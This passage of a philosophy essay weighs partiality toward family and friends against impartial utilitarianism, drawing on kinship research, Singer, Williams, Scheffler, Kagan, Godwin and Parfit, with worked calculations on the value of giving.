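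Parents also disliked being apart from their children at night. Women led the campaign to end communal sleeping, many kibbutzim took on heavy debts to enlarge family homes, and by 1994 only 3 out of 260 kept the practice. Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn argue in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* that the practice was "predestined to end". This somewhat supports Hooker's claim that the burden of teaching a moral code should count against it, since even people who had chosen to live by a collective ideal stopped separating themselves from their infants for its sake.

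The kibbutzim come close to separating parents' time from parents' money. The community gave everybody housing, food, clothing, health care and schooling, so parents had little chance to buy their own children a better start. Even so, four out of five infants who slept at home were securely attached. Sagi and colleagues measured one outcome in very young children and did not compare families who spent different amounts, so their study cannot show whether private spending helps older children. But these infants seem to have needed their parents in particular to come when they cried at night.

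### Tight kinship and distrust of strangers

Loyalty to relatives can also harm people outside the family. Researchers study this through *kinship intensity*, the degree to which people live within wide, close networks of relatives who expect their loyalty. It is high in societies of clans whose members marry one another and low in societies of small, monogamous households.

In *Kinship Systems, Cooperation and the Evolution of Culture*, Enke (2017) measured how tight different peoples' kinship systems were in the past and compared this with how their societies behave now. Where ancestral ties were loose, people tend to trust and cooperate with a wide range of others, and rely on universal moral principles and guilt to sustain cooperation. Where ancestral ties were tight, people readily help their own group but are more likely to distrust and cheat outsiders.

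Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, offer a historical explanation for part of this pattern. They propose that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's clans by forbidding marriages between cousins and other relatives, making people there more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard news release about the research, reports that diplomats in New York City from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them.

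Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough (2019), in *Kinship, fractionalization and corruption*, also found more corruption where people marry within their own group, both across and within countries. *Kin-based institutions and economic development* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a paper by Bahrami-Rad and others that links kinship intensity to lower economic development. The researchers measured development by regional income and by night-time brightness in satellite images. One of their methods compared neighbouring areas on either side of a boundary where kinship customs change sharply but geography is much the same.

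These findings are mostly correlations. People may rely on clans because their courts, police and banks do not work, so corruption may be a cause of tight kinship as well as an effect. Akbari and colleagues try to address this by using a region's historical exposure to the Church as an "instrument", a source of variation in marriage customs. This works only if the Church affected corruption in no other way, and it also ran schools, owned land and shaped the law. They say only that the relationship "could be causal". According to the Harvard release, researchers do not yet know which way causation runs between trust in strangers and national wealth. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, also says looser kinship is not simply better, since tight families provide a financial safety net.

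Experiments help establish cause, though on a much smaller scale. Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Kin and Ethnic Favoritism*, recruited siblings, members of the same ethnic group and strangers in three countries. In their game, one player could offer a bribe to another, who could then help the briber by taking money from a third person who had no say. Siblings favoured each other in all three countries. The third person lost more than the briber gained, so by the impartial measure this kind of loyalty makes things worse. Because the researchers varied who played with whom, we can be fairly confident that the family tie caused the favouritism, and a 2025 replication got similar results.

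Family expectations can also cost families money. In *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, Jakiela and Ozier (2015) gave people in Kenyan villages money to invest and varied whether others could see the returns. Women chose investments that hid how much they had started with, although this reduced their expected earnings. The effect was largest among women whose relatives attended. The women behaved as if relatives and neighbours would take more than 4 per cent of any income they could see, and nearly twice that if kin were watching.

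Kinship intensity measures clans and marriage customs, and a society of small households scores low on it even if its parents are devoted, so these findings are not evidence against reading to one's children. A utilitarian can allow care at home and forbid favours at work, as most people already do in the case of the professor on the hiring committee. The research does weaken the general claim that people do more good by looking after their own. Whether they do depends on what they give and who loses out as a result.

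### How people judge those who favour strangers

Partiality also affects whether people trust one another, which matters to a utilitarian because trust makes cooperation possible. McManus and colleagues found that people think less of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants. Some of the studies concerned people who chose between helping someone close to them and doing more good for strangers. Participants saw those who helped the person close to them as more moral and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money. They preferred such people as friends, spouses and bosses, but not as political leaders.

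Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2022), in *Biased Benevolence*, found that participants thought it less acceptable to help distant people when this meant not helping closer ones, even if the distant people would gain more. Participants were also less willing to cooperate with someone who did this. Together with the lower cooperation in the bystander experiments, this makes it likely that others treat a conspicuously impartial person less favorably.

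How much this supports partiality is less clear. Part of the penalty for impartiality comes from current expectations, and it would presumably shrink if more people gave to strangers. Participants also judged people who let down someone close to them, and a mother who feeds and comforts her son but skips the expensive holiday and gives the money away does not let him down. The exception for political leaders also fits the research on corruption, since people seem to want loyalty from those who deal with them personally and impartiality from those who govern them.

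### Singer's objection

Peter Singer accepts that utilitarians can justify some partiality, but thinks they can justify far less than people practise. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argued that if we can prevent something very bad from happening "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer thinks distance makes no difference in itself, so we should also help a starving child abroad. We can do this repeatedly, since other children will still be in danger after we help one.

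In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Peter Singer says that any principle people are likely to accept must recognise that parents will and should love their own children more than strangers' children, and will meet their own children's basic needs first. He denies that this entitles parents to buy their children luxuries while other children lack necessities. Peter Unger had already gone further in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), arguing that a typical well-off person must give away most of what she owns.

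Someone who values family life can still raise the objection. A parent can accept all the findings of the Bucharest study and still ask whether they justify buying a child a fourth pair of trainers. The answer depends partly on how much more a poor stranger would gain from the money.

### The value of $100

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. If *c* is a person's yearly income, then:

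*u*(*c*) = ln *c*, and the value of one extra dollar is 1/*c*

An extra dollar is worth 1/500 to someone who lives on $500 a year and 1/50,000 to someone who lives on $50,000, so it is worth 100 times as much to the poorer person. A payment of $100 is worth about 91 times as much to her, because each dollar she receives makes the next one worth slightly less. Her gain is ln 600 − ln 500 = 0.182, while the richer person's is ln 50,100 − ln 50,000 = 0.002.

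Nadia gave her own son a weight of 2. If he lives on $50,000 a year, her weighted value for giving him the $100 is 0.004, which is nowhere near 0.182. We can also work out how much she should spend on him before she starts giving to strangers. With a weight of *w*, a dollar for her son counts for *w*/*c*, and a dollar for a stranger on $500 counts for 1/500. These are equal when:

*c* = 500 × *w*

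So with a weight of 2, she should stop when he has $1,000 a year to live on, and with a weight of 5, at $2,500. She would need a weight of 100 to justify $50,000. (This assumes that there are more poor strangers than she can help, which is true of nearly every parent.)

The stranger's advantage can be large even if money loses its value more slowly than the logarithm implies. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is 1/*c*^η, where a higher η means that money loses its value faster as people get richer. The stranger's advantage is then 100^η, which is 100 if η is 1 (the logarithmic case) and 10 if η is 0.5. A weight of 2 would be enough only if η were about 0.15 or lower. At 0.15, a dollar would be worth half as much to someone on $50,000 as to someone on $500, which hardly anybody believes.

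### The weight a parent would need

Some gifts do more good than cash. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that four programmes saved a life for between $3,500 and $5,500 on average, using grants made from 2022 to 2024. Vitamin A supplements cost the least per life saved and mosquito nets the most. The following table uses the highest figure, $5,500, and assumes that each life saved adds 50 years of good life. The gains to the parent's own child are invented and deliberately generous.

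| Spending on one's own child | Cost | Lives the money could save | Years of life for strangers | Assumed gain to own child, in years of good life | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School trip | $1,000 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.1 | 91 |
| Weekly music lessons for ten years | $15,000 | 2.7 | 136 | 2 | 68 |
| Life-saving operation | $55,000 | 10 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Inheritance | $500,000 | 91 | 4,545 | 10 | 455 |

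Even if ten years of music lessons are worth as much to the child as two extra years of life, as in the table, her parent would have to count each year of her life as equal to 68 years of other children's lives to justify the lessons. Few partialists would defend that weight, and the case of one child or five suggests that many people hesitate at a weight of 5.

GiveWell's figures are estimated averages over past grants, so the next dollar may do less. But even if saving a life cost ten times as much, the lessons would still need a weight of about 7 and the inheritance a weight of about 45. The opportunities to save lives are not about to run out, either. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and most of these deaths would not happen at the death rates of rich countries.

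The operation is the hardest case for the impartialist. Hardly anyone would blame a parent for paying $55,000 to save her child, but according to the calculation, the money could save ten other children. A utilitarian who defends her has to do so as Parfit defends Clare, by appealing to the value of the love that moves her. That defence is much less plausible for the school trip, because a mother can love her son wholeheartedly and still refuse it.

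### Burnout, incentives, needs and trust

Defenders of derived partiality have several replies to these figures. One is that people who give too much burn out, as Railton's Juan warned. Suppose a woman earns $80,000 a year. If she gives away half of it and stops in despair after three years, she gives $120,000. If she gives a tenth for forty years, she gives $320,000, so the smaller share is better by the impartial standard. But if she could have kept up a fifth for forty years, she would have given $640,000. Burnout justifies keeping whatever she needs to keep giving, and most people have never tried to find out how much that is.

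Another reply is that parents work harder because they can spend the money on their children. A rule that took away everything above a modest income might leave less to give. That is a good reason for taxes and other public rules to let people keep a substantial part of what they earn. It is a weaker excuse for an individual, who can choose to keep working hard. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar complaint about talented people who say they will produce less unless they are paid more. Jakiela and Ozier's experiment shows that claims by relatives can discourage earning, so the incentive argument does not always support partiality toward family.

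The reply from children's real needs supports more partiality. Suppose feeding, housing and clothing a child in a rich country costs $10,000 a year, enough to save nearly two lives. A parent who sent the money abroad would leave her child hungry, or leave the state to look after him, perhaps in an institution that costs more and serves him worse. Her neglect would also do him the kind of harm that researchers found in children without families. So the impartial standard supports a firm rule that parents meet these needs. Some needs depend on what other children have; a teenager without a phone, for example, may have no social life. The reply therefore covers some things that look like luxuries, such as a basic phone, but not a more expensive one.

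The reply from social trust supports visible loyalty, such as turning up in a crisis. The experiments suggest that people who seem to lack this loyalty lose others' trust. But trust does not grow with the size of the gift, and people do not trust a father more for leaving his adult children a second house. The argument reverses for public officials, whom people trust more when they refuse to favour their relatives.

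### Time and money

Most of the evidence for partiality concerns time and attention, while most of the calculations against it concern money. If Nadia stopped reading to her son, no other child would automatically benefit, but if she stopped paying for his skiing, the money could help another child.

The separation is not complete, because some people can work extra hours for pay. Someone who earns $30 for an extra hour of work and donates it would, on the figures above, give another child about 100 days of life (30 ÷ 5,500 × 50 years). It is hard to believe that one more hour at home is usually worth that much. The studies do not show that it is, since they compare having a devoted adult with having almost none, not five hours of attention with four. The kibbutz infants spent 54 hours a week in group care, and most of those who slept at home were securely attached. The evidence therefore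 justifies a large core of parental time, especially in the early years and when a child is ill or frightened, but not every hour. In practice, many jobs offer no extra paid hours, and tired parents may not be much use at work or at home.

Inheritance has the least support. The people who receive it are often middle-aged, far older than the Bucharest children were when they needed a family. Leaving the money to strangers could not burn the parent out, because she would already have died, and she could have shown her children love in many cheaper ways. The hope of leaving something may have made her work harder, but that would justify a modest bequest more easily than a large one. The clearest exception is a son or daughter with a severe disability who will need care after both parents die. The money would pay for the personal care that the research supports, and perhaps nobody else would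 provide it.

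## Whether utility gives the right reason for loyalty

Even if the evidence had shown that impartial utility supports exactly as much partiality as most people accept, many partialists would still reject the utilitarian's account of it. When a mother sits up all night with her sick son, partialists think she owes him this because he is her son. A utilitarian thinks she ought to do it because people's lives go better overall when mothers behave like this. Partialists reply that this is the wrong reason, even if it would always lead her to stay with him.

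### The drowning wife and the hospital visit

A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, but not both. Bernard Williams, who made this case famous in 1981, thought that "it's my wife" should be all the motive the man needs. If he also has to reflect that general utility or some moral principle lets husbands save their wives, he has had "one thought too many".

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, gave a similar example, in which a friend visits you in hospital. If you ask why she came, you expect her to say something like "because you're my friend". You would be disappointed to hear that her visit promotes general happiness, and just as disappointed to hear that it was her duty, so the example is awkward for Kantians as well as utilitarians.

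Stocker concluded that modern ethical theories leave us with an unhappy choice. We can be moved by what a theory counts as valuable and miss out on goods such as friendship, or we can keep our friends and live with a split between our motives and our values, which he called "schizophrenia".

The problem with the husband who thinks too much may be that he has the wrong motive, that he is mistaken about why he ought to save his wife, or that his loyalty would disappear if circumstances changed. Utilitarians can answer the complaint about motives fairly well, but the other two are harder to answer.

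### The wrong motive

A utilitarian can agree with Williams about what the husband should be thinking. Railton's Juan visits Linda for her sake, and a man who calculated on the pier would probably be a worse husband even by the impartial standard. *Do Consequentialists Have One Thought Too Many?* (Mason, 1999) defends consequentialists against this reading of Williams.

Even a person who is always moved by whatever makes her acts right is less cold than the examples suggest. In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire compare her with someone who obeys a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. He can help his friend Joe only because the ball told him to, whereas she can help Joe because it will do Joe good, since Joe's gain is part of what makes her act right. Like Jackson's agent, she may be more strongly moved to help Joe than to help a stranger, if she is surer that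 her help will work.

Baker and Maguire think Joe might reasonably hope for more than this. She gives people's interests weight in proportion to her confidence that she can help, so she would turn to the stranger as soon as she had slightly better evidence about him. A utilitarian therefore does better to say that she should simply care more about Joe, and that the impartial standard explains why it is good for people to have friends like that. (Even then, friendship does not always call for a friend's motive. If Joe were her student, she should give his essay a high mark only because it was a good essay.)

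### The wrong justification

This reply separates a friend's motive from the justification for her action, and some partialists object to the separation. In *Partiality* (2013), Simon Keller says it would be "depressing" if we systematically misperceived our reasons in ordinary cases of partiality. A woman who helps her brother would say she did it because he was in trouble and he is her brother. If the utilitarian is right, her sincere explanation leaves out what justifies her action.

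People often act well without knowing the deepest reason why they should. Lange thinks the two sides have reached an impasse, because philosophers who derive partiality from impartial utility deny that our motives for partiality must match its justification.

Jeske (2008), in *Friendship and the grounds of reasons*, tries to make basic reasons of friendship look less mysterious. She imagines a lifeboat with room for one more person, and thinks that if I pull in a stranger and leave my best friend in the water, I have not done what I ought to have done. A utilitarian may ask how my friendship can matter so much when everyone has equal moral worth, especially if we became friends only because we lived next door to each other. Jeske answers that *every* reason depends on a relation between an agent and something in the world. The stranger's life is valuable no matter who is nearby, but it gives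 me a reason to act only if I can save her. If being able to help someone is a relation that matters, being her friend could matter too.

Jeske's argument shows that special reasons are not absurd, but a utilitarian can resist its comparison between friendship and the ability to act. Being able to act is a condition of having any reason at all, which is why Ridge set aside such references to the agent as trivial. Friendship is not such a condition, so Jeske still needs to show that it gives us reasons of its own.

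Parfit accepts that Clare can have the motive she ought to have and still act wrongly. Baker and Maguire object that the ideal of friendship recommends helping your friend *out of* your greater concern for her, so a theory on which the concern is right but the help is wrong captures only half of the ideal.

### What a friend would do if circumstances changed

Juan would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this willingness is the real problem. In one of their examples, an ambitious philosopher befriends a famous professor to advance his career. He never thinks about his career when they meet, and he is genuinely fond of the professor, but he would end the friendship if it stopped being useful to him. Cocking and Oakley think the sophisticated consequentialist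 is a false friend in much the same way, since she would end any friendship that stopped serving the good.

Elinor Mason replied in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998) that a consequentialist can take this danger into account. If real friendships are worth having, and a person who is always ready to leave cannot have them, then a consequentialist should not always be ready to leave. She should have a general disposition to be a friend, and Railton's condition should apply to that disposition as a whole rather than to each friendship. In Mason's example, Sam catches a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar. He should stop having friends at all, because his disposition to have them no longer does the most good. Such cases are rare, so most consequentialists can be loyal without worrying about them.

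Woodcock (2010) argues in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* that Mason's account makes consequentialists too loyal. He cites Robert Card's example of a friend who tries to draw me into drug use and a life of crime. On Mason's account, I could drop this friend only by giving up my disposition to have friends, and so losing my other friends. Woodcock adds the case of a friend who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors. Matthew Tedesco defends Mason by saying that such a relationship lacks the love and respect that make friendship worth having, so I could end it and keep the disposition. Woodcock doubts that the friendships people need are all so wholesome.

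Woodcock argues that a consequentialist should reconsider her friendships often enough to avoid indefensible loyalty, but not so often that she can no longer commit to anyone. He admits that the right balance is hard to find, and he warns against making it too comfortable. Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, had worked for the public good for more than fifty years with few close relationships and no sign of burnout. When a former colleague supported giving car makers more time to install air bags, Nader attacked her publicly, and later asked, "Personal loyalty for what?" Woodcock points out that Nader grew up in a stable and caring family, so even his life does not show that people can do without close ties altogether.

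Most of us do not want unconditional loyalty, and some conditions leave a friendship intact. Baker and Maguire describe an epidemiologist, living before long-distance communication, who may have to move overseas indefinitely at short notice to treat a rare disease. Her friend knows this, and they will not plan to buy a house together, but they can still care about each other. So a friend can put moral limits on her loyalty. Being ready to leave whenever she could do slightly more good elsewhere would be quite different, and Mason and Woodcock both give consequentialist reasons not to be that kind of friend.

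Baker and Maguire think this defence has a drawback for the consequentialist. The more general the dispositions she judges by their results, the more she leaves the rest of her life to other standards, such as those of friendship. A utilitarian might not mind this much, since she never wanted to think about utility at the hospital bedside.

### Projects, relationships and persons

Partialists who reject the utilitarian's explanation of loyalty need an alternative. Williams proposed that some commitments, which he called "ground projects", partly make a person who she is and give her a reason to go on living. If my friendship with Ann is one of them, that explains why I have a special reason to help her and you do not. The idea also helps explain why demanding the impartially best act can seem excessive. Baker and Maguire imagine a woman who finds her work on education policy fascinating but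 calculates that she could do slightly more good by taking a boring job at a hedge fund and giving away her pay. It seems too much to require her to give up work she cares about for such a small gain.

Projects are much worse at explaining duties. A drummer can give up the drums without wronging anyone, but a son may have to look after his elderly parents even if they have never been central to his life. *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, by Um, also argues that the view is too self-centred, because someone who helps a friend normally thinks about the friend, not her own commitments. Sarah Stroud has suggested that many relationships are *joint* projects, which can bind the people who share them. This fits a marriage better than a parent's relationship with a newborn baby, who has not joined in anything. Another possibility is to use projects to explain only what people may do, and something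 else to explain what they must do.

Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny think that friendships and family ties can be worth valuing for their own sake, and not only for the benefits they bring. On Scheffler's account, part of valuing a relationship this way is seeing the other person's needs as making special claims on you. So if I have good reason to value my friendship with Ann, I have good reason to accept those claims. The view also explains why people do not replace a friend with someone new who is just as funny and kind, since they have no history with the new person.

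A hard case for this view is a relationship with little value in it. A man whose father left before he was born may still feel that he owes him something when the father falls ill, though they have hardly any relationship to value. Some people would say that he owes his father nothing, which would fit Scheffler's view. Um finds it odd to give intrinsic value even to decent relationships. Keller objects that when we rush to help a friend we are thinking about her, not about the friendship, and the husband on the pier who thought "our marriage is valuable" would surely have had one thought too many as well. Kolodny replies that someone who values a relationship can still focus his concern on the other person. This is a good reply, but it is very similar to the utilitarian's reply about motives, so partialists who rely on it should be careful how they use Williams's example.

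Other philosophers, including Jeske and Thomas Scanlon, treat the fact that someone is my friend as a basic reason that needs no further explanation. Wu's 2025 defence of lawyers, which treats loyalty as one basic duty among several, could support a similar view of parents. This view need not find value in every relationship that binds us, but it does not explain why friendship gives us reasons when, say, being born on the same day does not.

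Keller thinks the other person is what matters. In his main example, you are on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver, and I am above you, where I can see better. I shout down that you have a good reason to throw it, then that someone is drowning, that it is someone you care about, that it is a good friend, and that it is Donald. Finally I tell you that Donald is inhaling water through his nose. Keller thinks your motive is complete once you hear that it is Donald, and that the news about his nose adds nothing. He concludes that your reason to help is Donald himself. Your friendship is only what Dancy calls an enabler, which lets Donald's good give you this reason.

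The obvious difficulty is that Donald matters no more than anyone else. Um points out that there is only one person in the water, so "someone is drowning" is already reason enough to throw the life preserver, and the case doesn't bear on preferring one person to another. Suppose instead that you fix a friend's car and somebody asks why you fixed hers rather than a neighbour's with the same problem. "Because she matters" doesn't answer the question, since the neighbour matters too. You have to say that she is your friend, so friendship looks like part of your reason. Errol Lord also worries that if friendship is what allows a person's good to give me reasons, strangers may have no claims on me at all, which hardly any partialist believes.

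The relationships view probably handles the full range of cases best, because it allows for duties as well as permissions and can explain why I should help this person rather than another. Um hopes to keep the advantages of both this view and the projects view by tracing reasons for partiality to the activities that make up a relationship, through which people create special value for each other.

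### Scheffler's prerogative

Before he wrote about relationships, Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, had defended a smaller departure from impartial morality. His "agent-centred prerogative" lets each person give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple M. You may do what you prefer unless a better alternative is available and:

loss to others if you do what you prefer > M × loss to you if you do the better act

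Suppose M is 5 and Amir could give up singing in a choir to volunteer at a shelter. He would lose 4 units of well-being by doing so. If he keeps singing, the people at the shelter will miss out on some benefit.

| Benefit the shelter would miss | Act utilitarian's verdict | Verdict with M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Must sing | May do either, if volunteering is no worse overall |
| 12 | Must volunteer | May do either |
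| 20 | Must volunteer | May do either |
| 21 | Must volunteer | Must volunteer |

In the top row singing is the best act, so the condition fails and the formula does not permit Amir to volunteer. Many people think he may volunteer, and Lange calls a permission to give up more than others gain a "self-sacrificing option". In the other rows the formula works as Scheffler intended. Amir may go on singing as long as the shelter loses no more than 20 units (5 × 4), and he may always do the impartially better thing if he prefers. The formula therefore gives him a real option, which the weight of 2 in Nadia's ranking did not give her.

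Scheffler justifies the prerogative by arguing that people naturally care about their own lives and projects out of proportion to their importance in the impartial total, and that morality may reasonably take this into account. He rejects the cruder idea of giving everyone half their time off from morality. That would divide each person into an egoist and a consequentialist and put no moral limits on what the egoist did.

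The prerogative covers personal relationships as well as hobbies, but it only permits partiality and doesn't require it. Scheffler suggests adding that people may not neglect obligations they have voluntarily taken on merely to benefit themselves. Even then, Maria may neglect her daughter to reform two other parents, and Kimbo may let his daughter die to save two strangers. A partialist who believes in special obligations will want more than this. Scheffler also leaves the size of M open, and it would have to be about 68 by the earlier figures to cover ten years of music lessons.

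### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan argued that a prerogative of this kind permits far too much. Most people think they do not have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If M is large enough to let me keep the money, he says, it is also large enough to let me kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In both cases someone dies and I end up $10,000 better off, and the formula measures how much others lose but not whether I cause the loss.

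Scheffler replies that I do not really give up the same amount in each case. A murderer gets his $10,000 along with fear, shame and the risk of prison, so he gives up little or nothing by not killing. Someone who pays to save a stranger just loses the money. Similarly, I give up almost nothing by not posting poisoned food to people abroad, but a great deal by feeding them.

This works for most people, but apparently not for a psychopath who would feel no shame and expects to get away with killing. Scheffler doubts that killing would be good even for him. He adds that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic, whereas one in which they keep their savings is merely far from ideal. But no single murder has such consequences, and the formula applies to single acts.

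A better reply is to change the prerogative, so that people may favour their own interests only if they do not harm others in doing so. Scheffler once thought this was unstable, because if harming someone for my own benefit is worse than failing to help, harming seems to be worse in general, and then it should be wrong to harm one person even to prevent greater harm to others. He finds that last prohibition hard to justify. He later decided that a ban on harming for one's own benefit could have a different basis, such as that rules against harming people are easier to teach, internalise and obey than rules requiring us to prevent harm.

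This reply seems consistent, and it rules out the murder. But on this version, the permission to favour ourselves is basic, while one of its most important limits depends on which rules work well in practice, the same kind of consideration that Hooker and Hare use to defend family loyalty.

### Loving a child for her own sake

Impartialists can point out that a person's reason for acting within a practice often differs from the reason for having the practice. In John Rawls's example, we may keep punishment because it benefits society, but punish a particular man because he broke the law. Cocking and Oakley themselves accept that a doctor who would keep practising only while it paid for his trips to the opera could still be an admirable doctor. Similarly, a mother can love her son for his own sake, and impartial utility can explain why it is good that parents love their children this way.

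The ambitious philosopher is a poor comparison for such a mother. He values the professor's company as a means to his career, whereas her son's happiness is part of impartial utility rather than a means to it, and would count just as much if nobody else benefited. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Woodcock quotes, goes further. She thinks our concern for someone is intense enough to reflect how much that person's life matters only in a loving relationship. If she is right, a father who adores his daughter is not exaggerating her importance, though he may be overlooking that other people's daughters are just as important.

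An impartialist can also explain why Jeske's friend in the water feels betrayed. Friends invite each other to rely on them, and friendship would be worth much less if nobody could complain when a friend let them down. But an act utilitarian cannot easily explain why she would still have a complaint if saving the stranger were slightly better, after counting her feelings and every effect on friendship. The utilitarian has to say that nobody wronged her, even though she feels betrayed and it is good that friends feel this way. If she was in fact wronged, some of what we owe our friends does not come from impartial utility.

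## Objections to treating partiality as basic

If I wrong my friend by saving a stranger from drowning instead of her, even though saving the stranger does slightly more good, then at least some partiality is basic. Impartialists have several arguments that no partiality can be basic, and one of the oldest concerns the word "my".

### Godwin and the pronoun "my"

William Godwin, an English radical and novelist, set out the argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). Archbishop Fénelon's palace is on fire, and you can save either him or his servant. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice. Godwin thought you should save Fénelon even if the servant is your parent. In the first edition, the servant is a chambermaid and your mother. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William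 Godwin* (2000), later editions make the servant a valet and your father. Godwin added that the valet ought to choose to die.

Godwin asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn the decisions of impartial truth. His chapter, reprinted in Ethics of Suicide's *William Godwin*, also considers the reply that you owe your father your life and upbringing. Godwin answers that a benefactor deserves gratitude for his good will, which is worth the same whether he helped you or somebody else. So two men can't both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor can't be both better and worse than the other.

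When Godwin asks what magic there is in the pronoun "my", he treats a relation as if it were a property like roundness, as Moore's argument against egoism does. A partialist need not think that her father is a better man than Fénelon, the archbishop Godwin would save instead. She thinks she has a reason to save her father that other people lack, and she can accept that they have equally good reasons to save theirs. She thinks this reason comes from the long history in which he brought her up, which "he is my father" sums up, and not from the pronoun. One could ask the same question about "I promised", and most people think it matters a good deal who made a promise.

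Many relationships we describe with the word "my" do not justify partiality. *The Special Obligations Objection* notes that people have often favoured members of their own race, sex or religion in ways we now condemn, and suggests that some kinds of partiality we still accept may also be indefensible. A partialist therefore has to explain why friendship justifies partiality and race does not. Scheffler and Kolodny can say that friends have a shared history that gives them good reason to value their relationship, while two strangers of the same race do not. This seems a good enough answer for friends, but it is harder to apply to blood relatives who have never met.

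Godwin's example makes impartiality look easier to defend than it is, because Fénelon's book would help thousands of people. Suppose the man in the other room is an ordinary stranger with as much to live for as your father, and nobody else's interests are at stake. An act utilitarian has to say that you may toss a coin to decide whom to save. Someone who agreed with Godwin about Fénelon might well refuse to toss it.

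John Cottingham, who defends partiality, also questions whether the impartial standpoint supports equal concern at all. In *Ethical credentials of partiality* he imagines Gerard, a "lager lout" with no talent that might enrich his own life or anyone else's, and asks why an impartial spectator should think that Gerard's life matters as much as a brilliant scientist's. A utilitarian can answer that an hour of Gerard's pain counts as much as an hour of the scientist's. But she has to admit that this kind of equal concern may still require her to save the scientist, as Godwin thought it required him to save the archbishop.

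### Parr's sermon and Godwin's reply

In April 1800 Samuel Parr, a clergyman and classical scholar, preached a sermon in London attacking the doctrine of "universal philanthropy". He thought it weakened the affections people need every day and could excuse insensibility "where other men feel". Godwin, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), replied that he and Parr agreed on the criterion of virtue, whether an action tends to increase the general balance of pleasure. They differed in emphasis, since Parr mostly spoke about people's motives for acting well. Godwin distinguished the criterion from the motive sixty years before Mill did.

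Godwin conceded that he had been wrong about motives. In *Political Justice* he had argued that his system and ordinary morality would usually recommend the same acts, but for different motives. He now thought the motives should usually be the same too, so that a man should provide for his children because he loves them. He quoted his own memoir of his wife, the feminist writer Mary Wollstonecraft, who had died in 1797, the year they married. In it he had written that family life stirs a man's feelings and can make him readier to help strangers.

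But Godwin kept impartial utility as his criterion. He thought his child deserved his attention because the child was "one in the great congregation of the family of the whole earth" and because a father knows his own child's needs best. He did not admire a parent who would let millions perish rather than see his child suffer a moment's displeasure. He thought people should remind themselves of the general good as often as the pious say their prayers, and that he should spend part of each day helping strangers.

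Godwin added that few people would severely blame a son who saved his father from the fire instead of Fénelon without hesitation, because the same feeling leads to a thousand good actions. He thought saving the father might even be right, if breaking the habit of family affection would do more harm in the long run than losing Fénelon. Anyone who did save Fénelon would have to act out of passionate concern for the people Fénelon would benefit. Godwin regretted using an author as his example, because the benefits of books are too remote to strike the imagination, and wished he had chosen a statesman on whose life a nation's freedom depended.

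By 1801 Godwin had come close to Parfit's idea of blameless wrongdoing and to the defence of useful dispositions. These concessions answer most of Parr's complaint, which was about the effects of impartial ideas on people who take them seriously. They do not answer a partialist who thinks that a father has a claim on his son regardless of how much good results.

### Crisp on Parfit's later view

Crisp (2018), in *Parfit on Love and Partiality*, notes that people generally read Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* as a case for greater impartiality, but that Parfit seems readier in his later *On What Matters* to accept reasons to give priority to those we love. Crisp, who has also published a lecture called *Against Partiality*, raises problems for Parfit's arguments, including an argument that rests on Parfit's reductionism about personal identity.

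Reductionists think that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. If these connections give me reason to care especially about my own future, then perhaps I also have reason to care especially about the people I love, since I am connected to them too, through shared memories and plans.

One difficulty is that a mother shares no memories or plans with her newborn but many with her colleagues. Another is that reductionism can also support impartiality. If the difference between my future and yours is less deep than we usually suppose, it may matter less which of us gets a benefit. Parfit drew similar conclusions in 1984.

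### Parents who defeat their own aims

Parfit's best-known objection to partial morality is that parents who follow it successfully can leave all their children worse off. Suppose Nadia and Owen must each choose, without knowing what the other will do, between giving 5 units of well-being to their own child and giving 8 units to the other's child.

| | Owen helps his daughter | Owen helps Nadia's son |
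|---|---|---|
| **Nadia helps her son** | Son 5, daughter 5 | Son 13, daughter 0 |
| **Nadia helps Owen's daughter** | Son 0, daughter 13 | Son 8, daughter 8 |

Nadia and Owen can each give 5 units of benefit to their own child or 8 to the other's child. If Nadia gives her son's good a weight of 2, she will compare 10 with 8 and help him, whatever Owen does. Owen will reason in the same way about his daughter, so each child will get 5. If both parents were impartial, each would help the other's child, and both children would get 8.

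Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if each person achieves the aims it gives her less fully when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. Pure do-gooders defeat their aims only indirectly. Parfit thought that direct self-defeat need not refute a theory of self-interest, which only tells each person separately what to do. But a morality is supposed to be something people can live by together, so he thought it should at least not fail when everyone follows it.

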